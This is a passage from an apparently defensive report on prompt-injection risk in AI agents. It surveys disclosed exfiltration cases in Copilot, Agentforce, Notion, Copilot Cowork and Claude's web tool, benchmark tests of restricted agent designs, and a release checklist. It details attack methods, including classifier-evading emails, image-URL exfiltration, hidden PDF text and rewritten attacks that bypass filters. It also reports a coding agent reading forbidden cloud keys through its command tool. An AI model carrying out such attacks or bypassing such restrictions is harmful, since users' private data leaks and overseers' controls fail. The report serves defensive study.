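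Ready-made agents may not offer this arrangement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review they could neither inspect nor control. A company may therefore need to add its own approval step outside the agent.

Reviewers can't be relied on to report when their attention slips. A study of 12 people in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they often didn't notice. The shop could insert an occasional false claim to see whether the manager refuses it. Yu, Jia and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

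Under these conditions, requiring approval for large refunds is a reasonable alternative to removing the agent's power to issue them. Approval works poorly for `fetch_url`, because the agent might load hundreds of pages a day and a reviewer would have to check each web address for hidden private data. The shop should still count an agent that relies on such approvals as holding all three powers.

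### A fair test of human approval

A better study would follow people doing their own jobs for several weeks, with harmful requests as rare as they are at work. It should be run by someone who sells none of the safeguards being tested. It would test human approval, an automated check, both together, and a fixed limit on the agent's powers on the same requests, and count the legitimate work each one blocked.

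Such a study is feasible. If 100 reviewers each handled 50 requests a day for ten weeks, and one request in 500 was a planted attack, the study would produce about 500 decisions on attacks. Some approval prompts should also contain wrong or incomplete summaries, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, to test whether reviewers check the software's summaries.

If people given clear prompts still refused most of the attacks in the tenth week, Meta's exception would be justified for that kind of work. If their refusal rate fell towards the 5% that Anthropic saw late in its sessions, companies would have to remove the power or find a check that doesn't depend on a person's attention.

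## Whether teams can find every dangerous path in advance

A company can remove a path, narrow it or require approval for it only if someone there knows the path exists. The online shop could make a manager approve every large refund and never notice that an image in one of its agent's emails can carry a customer's details to a stranger. Researchers have found overlooked paths of this kind in products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Notion and Anthropic, which have far more security engineers than most companies that will be mapping their agents' paths.

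### Five paths found after release

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs found both untrusted input and an outward action in Copilot. A quick review might have missed both, because only employees can talk to Copilot and, when Aim Labs examined it, it could reach only the company's own resources.

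Anyone could email an employee, and Copilot might read that email when the employee asked about a related subject. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email covering many subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave. They addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got it past Microsoft's injection classifier.

The data left through Copilot's answer. An image's web address can carry stolen text, and a browser requests the image without anyone clicking. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers but missed those written in an alternative format. The browser could also load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own, but one approved Teams address fetched any other web address passed to it, which let the stolen text reach the attacker's server.

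Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had released a fix by June, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection against a product in use, meaning the victim did not have to click anything.

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which it called ForcedLeak. Many companies use a Salesforce form on their websites to collect potential customers' details. Noma's researchers typed instructions into such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that enquiry, the agent also collected other people's email addresses and put them in the web address of an image.

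Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but its list still included one whose registration had expired. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that researchers bought the domain for $5. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates the second change to 8 September.

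Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list ten agent actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, for which the company had already added human confirmation in August 2025 to limit prompt injection. Those confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent leaked the data while answering a question. A newer product, Agentforce Coworker, hides web addresses unless an administrator has listed them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. This is a safer default, but each customer now has to notice if a domain on its list expires.

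Notion, an app for shared notes and databases, released version 3.0 with AI agents in September 2025. A day later, Willison described an attack by Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity. In the attack, a user asks the agent to summarise a PDF that contains instructions in white text on a white background. The agent follows the instructions, reads the team's client list and each client's revenue, and passes its search tool a web address containing the data. The tool accepts addresses as well as search terms, so the search sends the data to the attacker.

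Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, and The Decoder later reported a security update. In January 2026, PromptArmor disclosed another channel in Notion, an image that the browser loaded before the user approved the agent's edit (hapticpaper (2026), in *Notion AI*).

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a different product from Anthropic's Cowork, carries out office tasks with the employee's permissions. Microsoft tells customers that Copilot Cowork asks before sending an email or posting a Teams message. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026 that it did not ask when the recipient was the employee using it. That exception looks harmless because the employee is already allowed to read everything in the message.

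In PromptArmor's demonstration, an employee installs a skill file from the internet. Five of its 81 lines are malicious. The employee then asks for a review of the week's work, and the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The agent creates download links to the employee's files that work for anyone who has them.
2. It sends the employee a Teams message with images whose web addresses contain those links.
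3. The employee opens the message, and Teams requests the images from the attacker's server.
4. The attacker reads the links in the requests and downloads the files.

The attack worked in all five trials. The same text worked when PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, although Anthropic had reported that a single attempt against that model succeeded about 0.1% of the time.

PromptArmor presented this as a risk in the product's design, so it had no patch to recommend. Administrators could block downloads of sensitive files from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, which would prevent the agent from creating the links. Employees could then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

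The fifth case is Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's web tool, in which Claude revealed a user's name by following links that each stood for one letter. The private data came from Claude's memories of earlier conversations. Paul's site showed the malicious page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the address would not have seen it. *The Read-Only Lie*, by dyb, points out that the tool could only request pages, but the requests carried information out. Each visit can reveal one of 26 letters, which is up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten visits.

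When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, it warned that using it with both untrusted input and sensitive data risked leaks (Willison, 2025). It also told Paul that it had already found this particular vulnerability, which it has since fixed.

| Product | Where the attacker's text entered | Data at risk | How the data left | Question that would have exposed the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
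| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An email from anyone | Emails, files and chats | An image request, passed on by a trusted Teams address | Can a trusted domain forward a request somewhere else? |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | A public web form | Sales contacts | An image on a trusted domain that had expired | Who owns each trusted domain today? |
| Notion 3.0 | An uploaded PDF | The client list | A search tool that accepted web addresses | What does the tool do if the model gives it an address? |
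| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | A skill file from the internet | The employee's stored files | Images in a message to the employee | What does the recipient's software load when the message opens? |
| Claude's web tool | A web page | Memories of past conversations | The choice of links on a fetched page | Can an outsider add to the list of addresses the agent may open? |

### Why the exits are easy to miss

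These questions are easy to write after the attacks, but before release a team would have had to think of them among many others that revealed no danger. A customer who thought to ask them could still have answered most of them by experiment. For Notion, a customer could have given the search tool the address of a server they controlled and checked whether the server received a request.

The dangerous path in EchoLeak was harder to find. Ravia found the Teams address only after a long search through the approved domains, and knew of no setting that a customer could have changed to prevent the attack. Aim Labs sells protection for AI systems, but its account is detailed enough to support this claim. A company that buys an agent therefore depends partly on the supplier's map of dangerous paths, which it may never see.

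The source of untrusted text and the private data were fairly obvious in all five products. Anyone can email a company or fill in its web form, and an office assistant reads office files. The overlooked part was how data could leave. In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the Copilot Cowork attack, the software that displayed the agent's text made the request that sent the data out. A network rule covering only the agent's own connections would not have applied. A team should therefore list every program that displays what the agent writes and check whether it loads images or link previews.

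The support agent could have the same problem even after the shop restricts it. Suppose the shop removes `fetch_url` and lets `send_reply` write only to the customer's verified address. An attacker's ticket reaches the help articles through the nightly copying job, and the agent reads it while helping an honest customer. The attacker wrote the ticket to make the agent add an image to its reply, with the customer's details in the image's web address. The reply goes to the customer, but if their email program loads the image, the details go to the attacker. The shop could close this path by sending replies as plain text with any web addresses removed.

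Teams can also overlook a way to reach private data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes PromptArmor's November 2025 attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. By default, Antigravity refused to open files on a project's ignore list, which included the file holding the user's Amazon cloud keys. The model found it could still read the file by using its tool for running commands. The default list of permitted websites also included a service that lets anyone create an address and see the requests sent to it.

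An agent can be unsafe even when a team has correctly mapped what it can do. Any map of a coding agent would show that it can read web pages and run code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack by Johann Rehberger in which the user only asked for a summary of a web page, yet Claude Code ran the attacker's program in as many as four in five attempts.

Disclosed cases cannot show how often mapping finds every dangerous path, because researchers publish only when they find a path the team missed. They also tend to choose well-known products and harms that are easy to demonstrate. That may explain why all five cases involve data theft rather than false refunds, although an agent with a refund tool may be just as exposed.

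### Labelling 12,230 tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* avoids part of this selection problem by examining a large collection of servers, whether or not anyone had reported a flaw in them. The researchers behind *Parasites in the Toolchain* gathered 1,360 MCP servers from three public directories and labelled their 12,230 tools in three steps:

1. A language model read the descriptions and inputs of all of a server's tools together. It marked any tool that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out.
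2. Three people checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.
3. Software told an agent to use each remaining tool, with planted test data where possible. A language model and the three reviewers then checked the logs to see whether the tool had done what its label claimed.

The first two steps left 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. Only 1,062, or 8.7% of the total, passed the third. These belonged to 370 servers, or 27.2% of the servers in the collection.

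The true number of risky tools is probably higher than 1,062. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard for the researchers to get, such as those that required a credit card or a company login. Others needed databases or desktop programs that were difficult to set up at scale. Servers that require a company login are more likely to hold company data, so the test may have missed many of the tools that matter most to a business.

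In total, 128 servers could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. The paper's lower figures of 121, 149 and 89 leave out servers with more than one of these powers.

Some of the exits were in unexpected places. Email and communication servers were the most likely to have one (20 of 54), followed by project-management servers (19 of 125). An agent can leak data by creating a task on a board that an outsider can read, but a reviewer may think of the board as internal.

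When the model labelled tools in the study's first step, it found 98% of the risky capabilities that the reviewers confirmed, and about 85% of its labels were correct. The 98% may be too high, because the reviewers saw the model's summary and reasoning before they decided and could have repeated its mistakes. The three reviewers were trained on the same definitions but sometimes gave the same tool different labels. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

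Checking a label took 21 seconds on average. At that speed, a person would need about ten minutes to check the 27 tools that GitHub's server used to load together, so few companies could object to the time required.

However, faster labelling may be less thorough. In one of the paper's examples, the model marked a tool that searches several websites only as a source of outside text. That may be correct for that tool, but the model would probably have given Notion's search tool the same label, even though Notion's tool could also send data out. A reviewer would have had to try passing it a web address to discover this.

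### How combining servers creates a path

Only two of the 1,360 servers supplied all three powers. Most of the danger comes from connecting several servers to one agent, because each can supply a different power.

The published counts allow a rough calculation of how quickly the danger grows. Suppose a company picks servers from this collection at random. The chance that it gets all three powers is 1 minus the chance that at least one power is missing from the whole set:

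| Servers connected | Chance of holding all three powers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

Companies do not pick servers at random, and they can reach all three powers much sooner. An employee who wants help with office work may connect a web reader, a file reader and an email account, and those three servers together provide all three powers.

The researchers tested whether such combinations could leak data in practice. They built ten sets of three tools, nine of them by randomly combining popular tools from different servers, and connected them to the coding application Cursor with approval prompts switched off. They then ran ten attacks on each set. Nine of the ten sets leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attacks succeeded. The set containing the web reader, file reader and Gmail leaked data in eight of its ten attacks.

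One set leaked data from a tool that lists the agent's recent tool calls, which few reviewers would think of as a store of private data. The set that never leaked combined a web reader, a work planner and a catalogue of music recordings. The researchers concluded that these tools had too little in common for a planted instruction to lead the agent naturally from one to the next. A team should not rely on this, because a different attacker might write an instruction that connects the tools more convincingly.

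Whether an attack succeeded also depended heavily on the model. In a second test, the researchers attacked the web, file and Gmail combination in up to five applications, using three styles of instruction. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 leaked the file in 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. These models are all old now, and the researchers did not adapt their attacks to the resistant ones. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would follow these paths, though it is good evidence that the paths are real.

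### Maps go out of date

A correct map of an agent's dangerous paths can become wrong even if no one at the company changes the agent. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the internet for live MCP servers four times in July 2026 and confirmed 640. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond three days later.

Some of those servers may only have been offline briefly. Many were short-lived projects on shared hosting platforms, so the suppliers a company chooses are probably more stable. But an abandoned address can be dangerous, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak shows. If a stranger can register the address of a server that has disappeared, any agent still set to connect there will receive the stranger's tools.

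Padilla tested 414 of the servers in depth and found that 380 lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to sign in and grant limited access. Some of these used other credentials, but in the 21 July scan, 106 servers let anyone call their tools without credentials. This affects who can write to each source. If a company leaves the server for its internal notes open to the internet, an outsider can add a note without sending an email or filling in a form.

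Padilla also argues that a live server can differ from its public listing, because the operator may run another version or change the settings. This is another reason for teams to take the list of tools from the server itself and to repeat the check after release.

These figures cover servers that anyone can find on the internet, while many companies keep theirs on private networks. Padilla also deliberately left out the risk of indirect prompt injection. The figures are therefore better evidence of how carelessly people run servers than of how often company agents leak data.

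### Paths that wait in memory

The nightly copying job in the shop creates a path that may stay unused for weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published between January 2021 and April 2026. None of the benchmarks among them tested attacks planted in one session that take effect in another.

Chu describes an attack called MINJA that used only ordinary queries and succeeded in planting entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. The attacker still needs a later session to read the entry and act on it.

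Chu classified the papers alone and mostly excluded suppliers' reports and conference talks, so suitable tests may exist elsewhere. Even so, a company should check whether its testers start every test with a fresh agent and an empty memory, because such tests will never find the shop's copying job. To find it, testers need to plant the text, let the scheduled jobs run and then open a new session as a different user.

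### Measuring what a map misses

To find out how good teams' maps of dangerous paths are, researchers would have to compare them with the paths that exist. They could study 100 agents that different companies are about to deploy. Half the teams, chosen at random, would label every tool and trace the paths, and the other half would do their usual access review. Each team would submit its finished map before testing began.

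Independent testers would then have a month to examine each agent, its settings and its connected servers, without seeing the map of dangerous paths. They would look for false payments and deleted records as well as leaks, and would include paths that run through the agent's memory. Repeating the tests six months later would show how quickly the maps had gone out of date.

Some paths would escape both the team and the testers. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches, and the same formula applies:

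estimated total = paths the team found × paths the testers found ÷ paths both found

Suppose a team lists 40 paths and the testers find 30, 24 of which the team had also listed. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, so the team missed about ten paths. The testers found six of these, and nobody found the other four. The formula assumes that the paths the team missed were no harder for the testers to find than the ones it listed. Some probably would be harder, so the true total would be higher.

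The study should also report how many teams found every exit, because an attacker needs only one. If a team has an independent 90% chance of spotting each of its agent's ten exits, its chance of spotting them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Reporting only the 90% average would hide the fact that about two-thirds of such agents still had an open exit.

Testing 100 agents for a month each would be expensive. Companies that already pay outsiders to attack their systems could supply much of the data more cheaply. Their teams would map the dangerous paths before the attack, and the companies would anonymously publish how the map compared with what the attackers found.

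If the maps contained nearly every path the testers found, companies could safely leave most powers in place and cut only the dangerous paths. If teams regularly missed paths, companies would need restrictions that also cover the ones nobody has listed. They could block every outside address by default, including the addresses of images in the agent's answers and messages, or keep private data away from any agent that reads strangers' text.

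## How many attacks restricted designs stop and how much work they lose

A company that can't be sure of finding every dangerous path may prefer a broad restriction, which also covers any it misses. In tests, broad restrictions stop most attacks, but the loss of legitimate work has ranged from none to almost everything the agent could do before.

### AgentDojo

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat account, a travel service and a bank. Costa and colleagues count 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and plants the attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return.

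Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. This produces two scores, the share of tasks completed and the attack success rate. Both matter because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no tasks.

AgentDojo's automatic check makes some mistakes. Costa and colleagues read 160 attacks that it had counted as successful against an ordinary agent, and judged that 152 had actually succeeded.

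### How fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text that claims to be an important message from the user to the AI assistant. A defence can score well just by recognising that style.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the attacks. The model had six attempts at each target and received only each version's success rate as feedback. When the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, the standard attack never got past a filter called PIGuard, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

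In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a December bill that an attacker had altered. PIGuard deleted the standard attack from the bill. A rewritten version of the attack added a "verification fee" of 0.01 and a notice that the payee's account had changed. None of this text read like a command to an AI, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

A model that already resists attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. For example, in the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

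### The main results

The table compares restricted agents with unrestricted ones. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, FIDES checks labels on data before each tool call, and Twin Agent passes only short hints to the agent that can act. CaMeL's original scores come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), which also reports tests of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules written for the task.

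| Design and source | Model | Test | Tasks completed, unrestricted → restricted | Successful attacks, unrestricted → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original result | o3 | AgentDojo | 84% → 77% | Not given → 0% |
| CaMeL, re-run by Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0.0% |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 |
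| Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| Only the task's tools, Alhindi | GPT-4o mini | AgentDojo, banking and Slack | 68% → 58% | 48% → 7% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, Iyer and Babu | A script that obeys every attack | RiskGate | 100% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Part of AgentDojo | 45.2% → 27.1%, under attack | 25.8% → 4.2% |

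Most of these rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, tasks and attacks differ. The exception is Hu and colleagues' comparison of CaMeL and Twin Agent on the same model, but they cut the number of times CaMeL could retry a failed plan from ten to three, which they say lowered its completion rate from about 35% to 30.9%. Twin Agent's one-point gain over the unrestricted agent is about one task in 97, which is too small to show an improvement.

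The FIDES row gives the four settings equal weight. Costa and colleagues instead emphasise that FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent's under the same security policies. That is a good reason to choose FIDES over adding policies to an ordinary agent, but a company deciding whether to restrict an agent at all also needs to know about the fall from 84% to 50%.

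### Giving an agent only the tools its task needs

Alhindi's experiment isolates the effect of removing tools. The agent ran in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and needed a separate permission for each function it called. seL4 is mathematically proven to enforce access limits in certain configurations, but Alhindi's prototype did not use one of them.

In one version, the agent had permission to call every function. In the other, it had permission to call only the functions used in AgentDojo's own solution to the task. Both versions showed the model the full list of functions, so an attacker could still get the model to request any of them. Under attack, the restricted agent attempted 2,095 calls to functions it didn't have permission for, and the kernel blocked them all.

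Running the agent on seL4 made little difference by itself. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time on the ordinary version of AgentDojo and 48% on seL4 with every function allowed. Restricting the functions cut the rate to 7%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by ten percentage points. With only 37 tasks, that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but the test was also too small to rule out a real loss.

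The 7% figure partly reflects how often GPT-4o mini followed the attacker's instructions. To remove that factor, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was allowed, and in 67 when only the restricted set was allowed. So about 27% of the attacks needed only functions that the user's task also needed.

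In the test with the real model, about half of the successful attacks used `send_money`. The agent needed that function to pay a bill, and its permission to use the function didn't limit who it could pay. A company could block many such attacks by also restricting payments to known payees.

Taking the permissions from the benchmark's solutions is a best case, as Alhindi acknowledges. A company rarely knows in advance exactly which tools a request will need, so the support agent might keep its refund tool while answering a question about opening hours.

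A model can choose the tools instead. Costa and colleagues tested a defence that asks GPT-4o to discard unnecessary tools before it starts work, and successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. This would be riskier for the support agent, because an outsider writes the request that determines which tools it keeps.

Risk-Aware Causal Gating also hides tools, but reveals the risky ones once something trustworthy has authorised them. Iyer and Babu tested it on RiskGate, their own benchmark. They also used seven real models to compare gating with a simpler filter that shows the next useful tool regardless of its risk. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time with the simpler filter and never with gating.

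All seven models had the same 25% rate because 20 of the 80 test tasks contained an unsafe shortcut that the simpler filter exposed. The result confirms that gating removes the tools it is designed to remove, but does not show how well it would work in a real office. When the researchers let planted text forge the authorisation, the rate under gating also rose to 25%.

### Attacks designed around the restrictions

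Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that control an agent from outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. They warn that most of the evidence for these defences comes from fixed attacks, as did the evidence that made filters look strong before *The Attacker Moves Second*. These defences are harder to beat than filters, because an attacker who fools the model still fails if separate software blocks the call.

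The researchers tested only Progent. Its checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them as the task proceeds. The researchers tried to get the model to loosen the rules by disguising the attacker's request as a necessary step that someone had already approved. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

The defence held, but the researchers suspect that the attack's gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey it. They also used a small model and only eight user tasks from each of three settings, and they did not try attacks that need only permitted tools. Alhindi's script suggests that those attacks are the main remaining danger. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this kind of defence.

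In broader tests by Ma and colleagues, rewritten attacks on AgentDojo succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL on five models, and at most 7.7% against Progent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, they succeeded up to 12.7% of the time against Progent. The attacks were adaptive, but the attacker had only six attempts and did not know which defence it faced.

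Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on coding tasks with GPT-5.2. The standard injection succeeded 97.0% of the time against an unrestricted agent and never against Twin Agent. They also tested an adaptive attack by an attacker who knew Twin Agent's design. It always made the agent that reads untrusted text pass on a malicious hint. The detector let at least one such hint through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the attack succeeded in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks. When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, every attack failed, but an attacker who can repeat an attempt might still succeed again.

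### Where the lost work comes from

In some tasks, the agent must decide what to do next based on text that an outsider could have written. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and "follow the instructions precisely". FIDES blocks this task by design.

Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 tasks as ones where the right next step depends on the data. This applies to 44% of banking tasks, 43% of Slack tasks, 10% of travel tasks and 5% of office workspace tasks. The losses are similarly uneven. When Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-5.4 mini, completion stayed at 70.0% for travel tasks but fell from 95.2% to 42.9% for Slack tasks. Twin Agent did worse than the unrestricted agent only on Slack tasks, completing 66.7% instead of 90.5%.

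Blocking all communication from the part that reads untrusted text can make an agent useless. Hu and colleagues tried this on the coding tasks, so the agent that changes the code could learn nothing from the bug report. No attack succeeded, but the agent didn't fix any bugs.

Missing tools cause other failures. In Alhindi's experiment, the model sometimes tried to call a function that the task didn't strictly need, and the task could fail when that call was refused. Showing the model only the tools it may use, as gating does, might avoid some of these failures.

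Policies can also be too strict for an agent to finish its work. When Costa and colleagues applied their policies to an ordinary agent, the share of Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, because reading almost any message blocked its later actions. In Iyer and Babu's system, setting the weight on risk too low made the agent fail half of the tasks that needed authorisation, because the system planned to use an unsafe shortcut and then withheld the tool for it.

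How much work Progent loses depends heavily on how well its rules fit the tasks. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4o mini's task completion on AgentDojo by only 3.5 percentage points. On the more open-ended AgentDyn tasks, the share completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent halved the number of tasks completed in the office workspace, where no attack had succeeded even without it.

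A better-fitting restriction can lose much less work. With ROPE, which checks where the sensitive values in a tool call came from, an agent using GPT-4o mini completed 43.3% of the AgentDyn tasks, and the success rate of rewritten attacks fell from 59.1% to 2.9%. Several researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be valuable.

Restrictions can also raise the cost of the tasks an agent completes. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an unrestricted agent, and that Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls in their test. Twin Agent roughly doubled the cost of each coding task. Gating increased token use much less, by about 17% over the simpler filter.

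### Whether stronger models shrink the loss

Much of the lost work comes from models using an unfamiliar design badly. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks even with its policies off, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent. The model mixed up the names of hidden variables or made unnecessary calls. Turning the policies on lowered the rate by only another 11 points.

OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made fewer of these mistakes. Using it shrank the gap between FIDES without policies and an ordinary agent from about 24 points to 6. With policies on, it raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

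The results for CaMeL are less consistent. It lost only seven points with o3 in its developers' test, but much more in Ma and colleagues' test of five other models. Their test left out the office workspace, and the attacks were the rewritten ones:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
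| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini lost less work than the older GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the most tasks without a defence but lost the most work with CaMeL. A model can evidently be good at ordinary tool use without being good at writing the programs that CaMeL requires.

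These models are all small or older. The flagship models of late 2026 would probably handle CaMeL and FIDES better, but they still couldn't complete a task that the policy forbids, such as obeying the landlord's notice.

Stronger models may also reduce the benefit of a restriction. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points and the share of tasks completed by 29.8 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack would do.

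### Whether the price is worth paying

A restriction pays for itself if:

attacks prevented × cost of each attack > tasks lost × cost of each lost task

Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, five of them malicious, and pays staff $5 to handle each ticket that its agent can't. If the shop's agent got the same results as Alhindi's restricted agent, staff would handle 1,000 extra tickets, costing $5,000, and the restriction would prevent about two successful attacks. The restriction would be worthwhile if the average successful attack cost more than about $2,400. With the figures for CaMeL and Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold would be about $230,000. An attack that stole every customer's record might cost that much, but a false refund would not.

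Benchmark tasks differ from support tickets, so a real shop's numbers could be very different. Companies that already run unrestricted agents could find out by randomly sending half of their requests to a restricted version. To reliably detect a drop from 80% to 78% of tickets resolved, the shop would need about 6,500 tickets in each group, which it would receive in about six weeks.

The shop should measure the time staff spend on unfinished tickets as well as count the failures, since some tickets would take a minute to finish and others an hour. It should also record each time someone restores a tool or loosens a policy, because a restriction that staff remove after a month provides no lasting protection, however well it worked in the trial.

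There would be too few real attacks to compare the security of the two versions, so outside testers would need to run adaptive attacks on a copy of each, including attacks that use only permitted tools.

If several companies published such results and the restricted agents resolved nearly as many requests as unrestricted ones, even a small risk of a serious breach would justify the restriction. If staff had to take back a third of the work, restriction would make sense only for agents that could cause very expensive harm. Results for each kind of task would be more useful than one average, because a company could then restrict its travel assistant if doing so lost little work, and look for another way to protect the agent that pays its bills.

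## A checklist to complete before shipping

The checklist below is in order because later steps depend on earlier ones. A team can't test a limit it hasn't set, and designing an approval screen for a tool is wasted work if the agent can do without that tool. The checklist starts with facts that supporters of all four views need, then covers the choices they disagree on, and ends with a named person accepting the remaining risk.

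Three people sign the checklist. The owner is the manager who wants the agent and has the authority to remove its tools. The engineer builds the agent. The reviewer understands security and had no part in building it. In a small company the owner and the engineer may be the same person, but the reviewer should always be someone else.

### The ten questions

| Item | Question | Evidence to record | Who signs | What blocks release |
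|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map | What can the agent read and do, and who can write what it reads? | Tools, credentials, sources, memory and sub-agents, with a reason for each label | Engineer | A tool or source without a label |
| 2. Combinations | Which routes lead from an outsider's text to harm? | Every route through private data, and every harmful path that needs none | Reviewer | A route that no later item deals with |
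| 3. Removal | Which tools can the agent do without? | A sample of real requests and the tools each one needed | Owner | A tool that nobody can justify with a real request |
| 4. Separation | Where can outsiders' text travel? | What passes between sessions, agents and stores, and in what form | Engineer | An outsider's free text reaching a part whose actions have no other limit |
| 5. Credentials and limits | What could an attacker do with direct use of the remaining tools? | Each limit, the system that enforces it, and a test at its boundary | Reviewer | A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions, or a credential the model can read |
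| 6. Approvals | Which actions wait for a person? | What the approver sees, and how many requests arrive each day | Owner | An approver who can't judge the request, or an approval that covers more than one exact call |
| 7. Attack tests | Do the limits hold against an attacker who adapts? | Scenarios, attempts, model version and every success | Reviewer | More harm than the owner has agreed to accept |
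| 8. Logs | Could the company reconstruct an attack? | The log of one test attack | Reviewer | An action that nobody can trace to a session |
| 9. Off switch | How fast can staff stop the agent and cancel its access? | The time a drill took | Owner | A shift on which nobody can do it |
| 10. Remaining risk | What can still go wrong, and what could it cost? | A short list, with a maximum loss where one exists | Owner, plus the executive responsible for any private data | Nobody with authority will sign |

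Supporters of all four views could give the same answers to items 1 and 2. People who want to remove a power would treat item 3 as decisive and refuse to release an unsupervised agent that still had all three powers. People who prefer separation would spend most of their effort on item 4, and those who expect manipulation to succeed would focus on item 5. Anyone who relies on resistant models and automated checks needs much stronger evidence for item 7, because the test results are their main reason for leaving the powers in place.

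Every team should know which of its protections a prompt injection could manipulate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action. OpenAI advises companies never to rely on an advisory check alone to stop an action that must not happen automatically.

### Redesigning the support agent

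The support agent arrives at item 3 with six tools, six routes through private data and two paths to an improper refund. Suppose the head of support examines 200 recent tickets and finds that the agent needed a web page for only eight of them, each time to find out where a parcel was. The shop removes `fetch_url`, which was both a source and a sink. One source, one sensitive store and two sinks remain:

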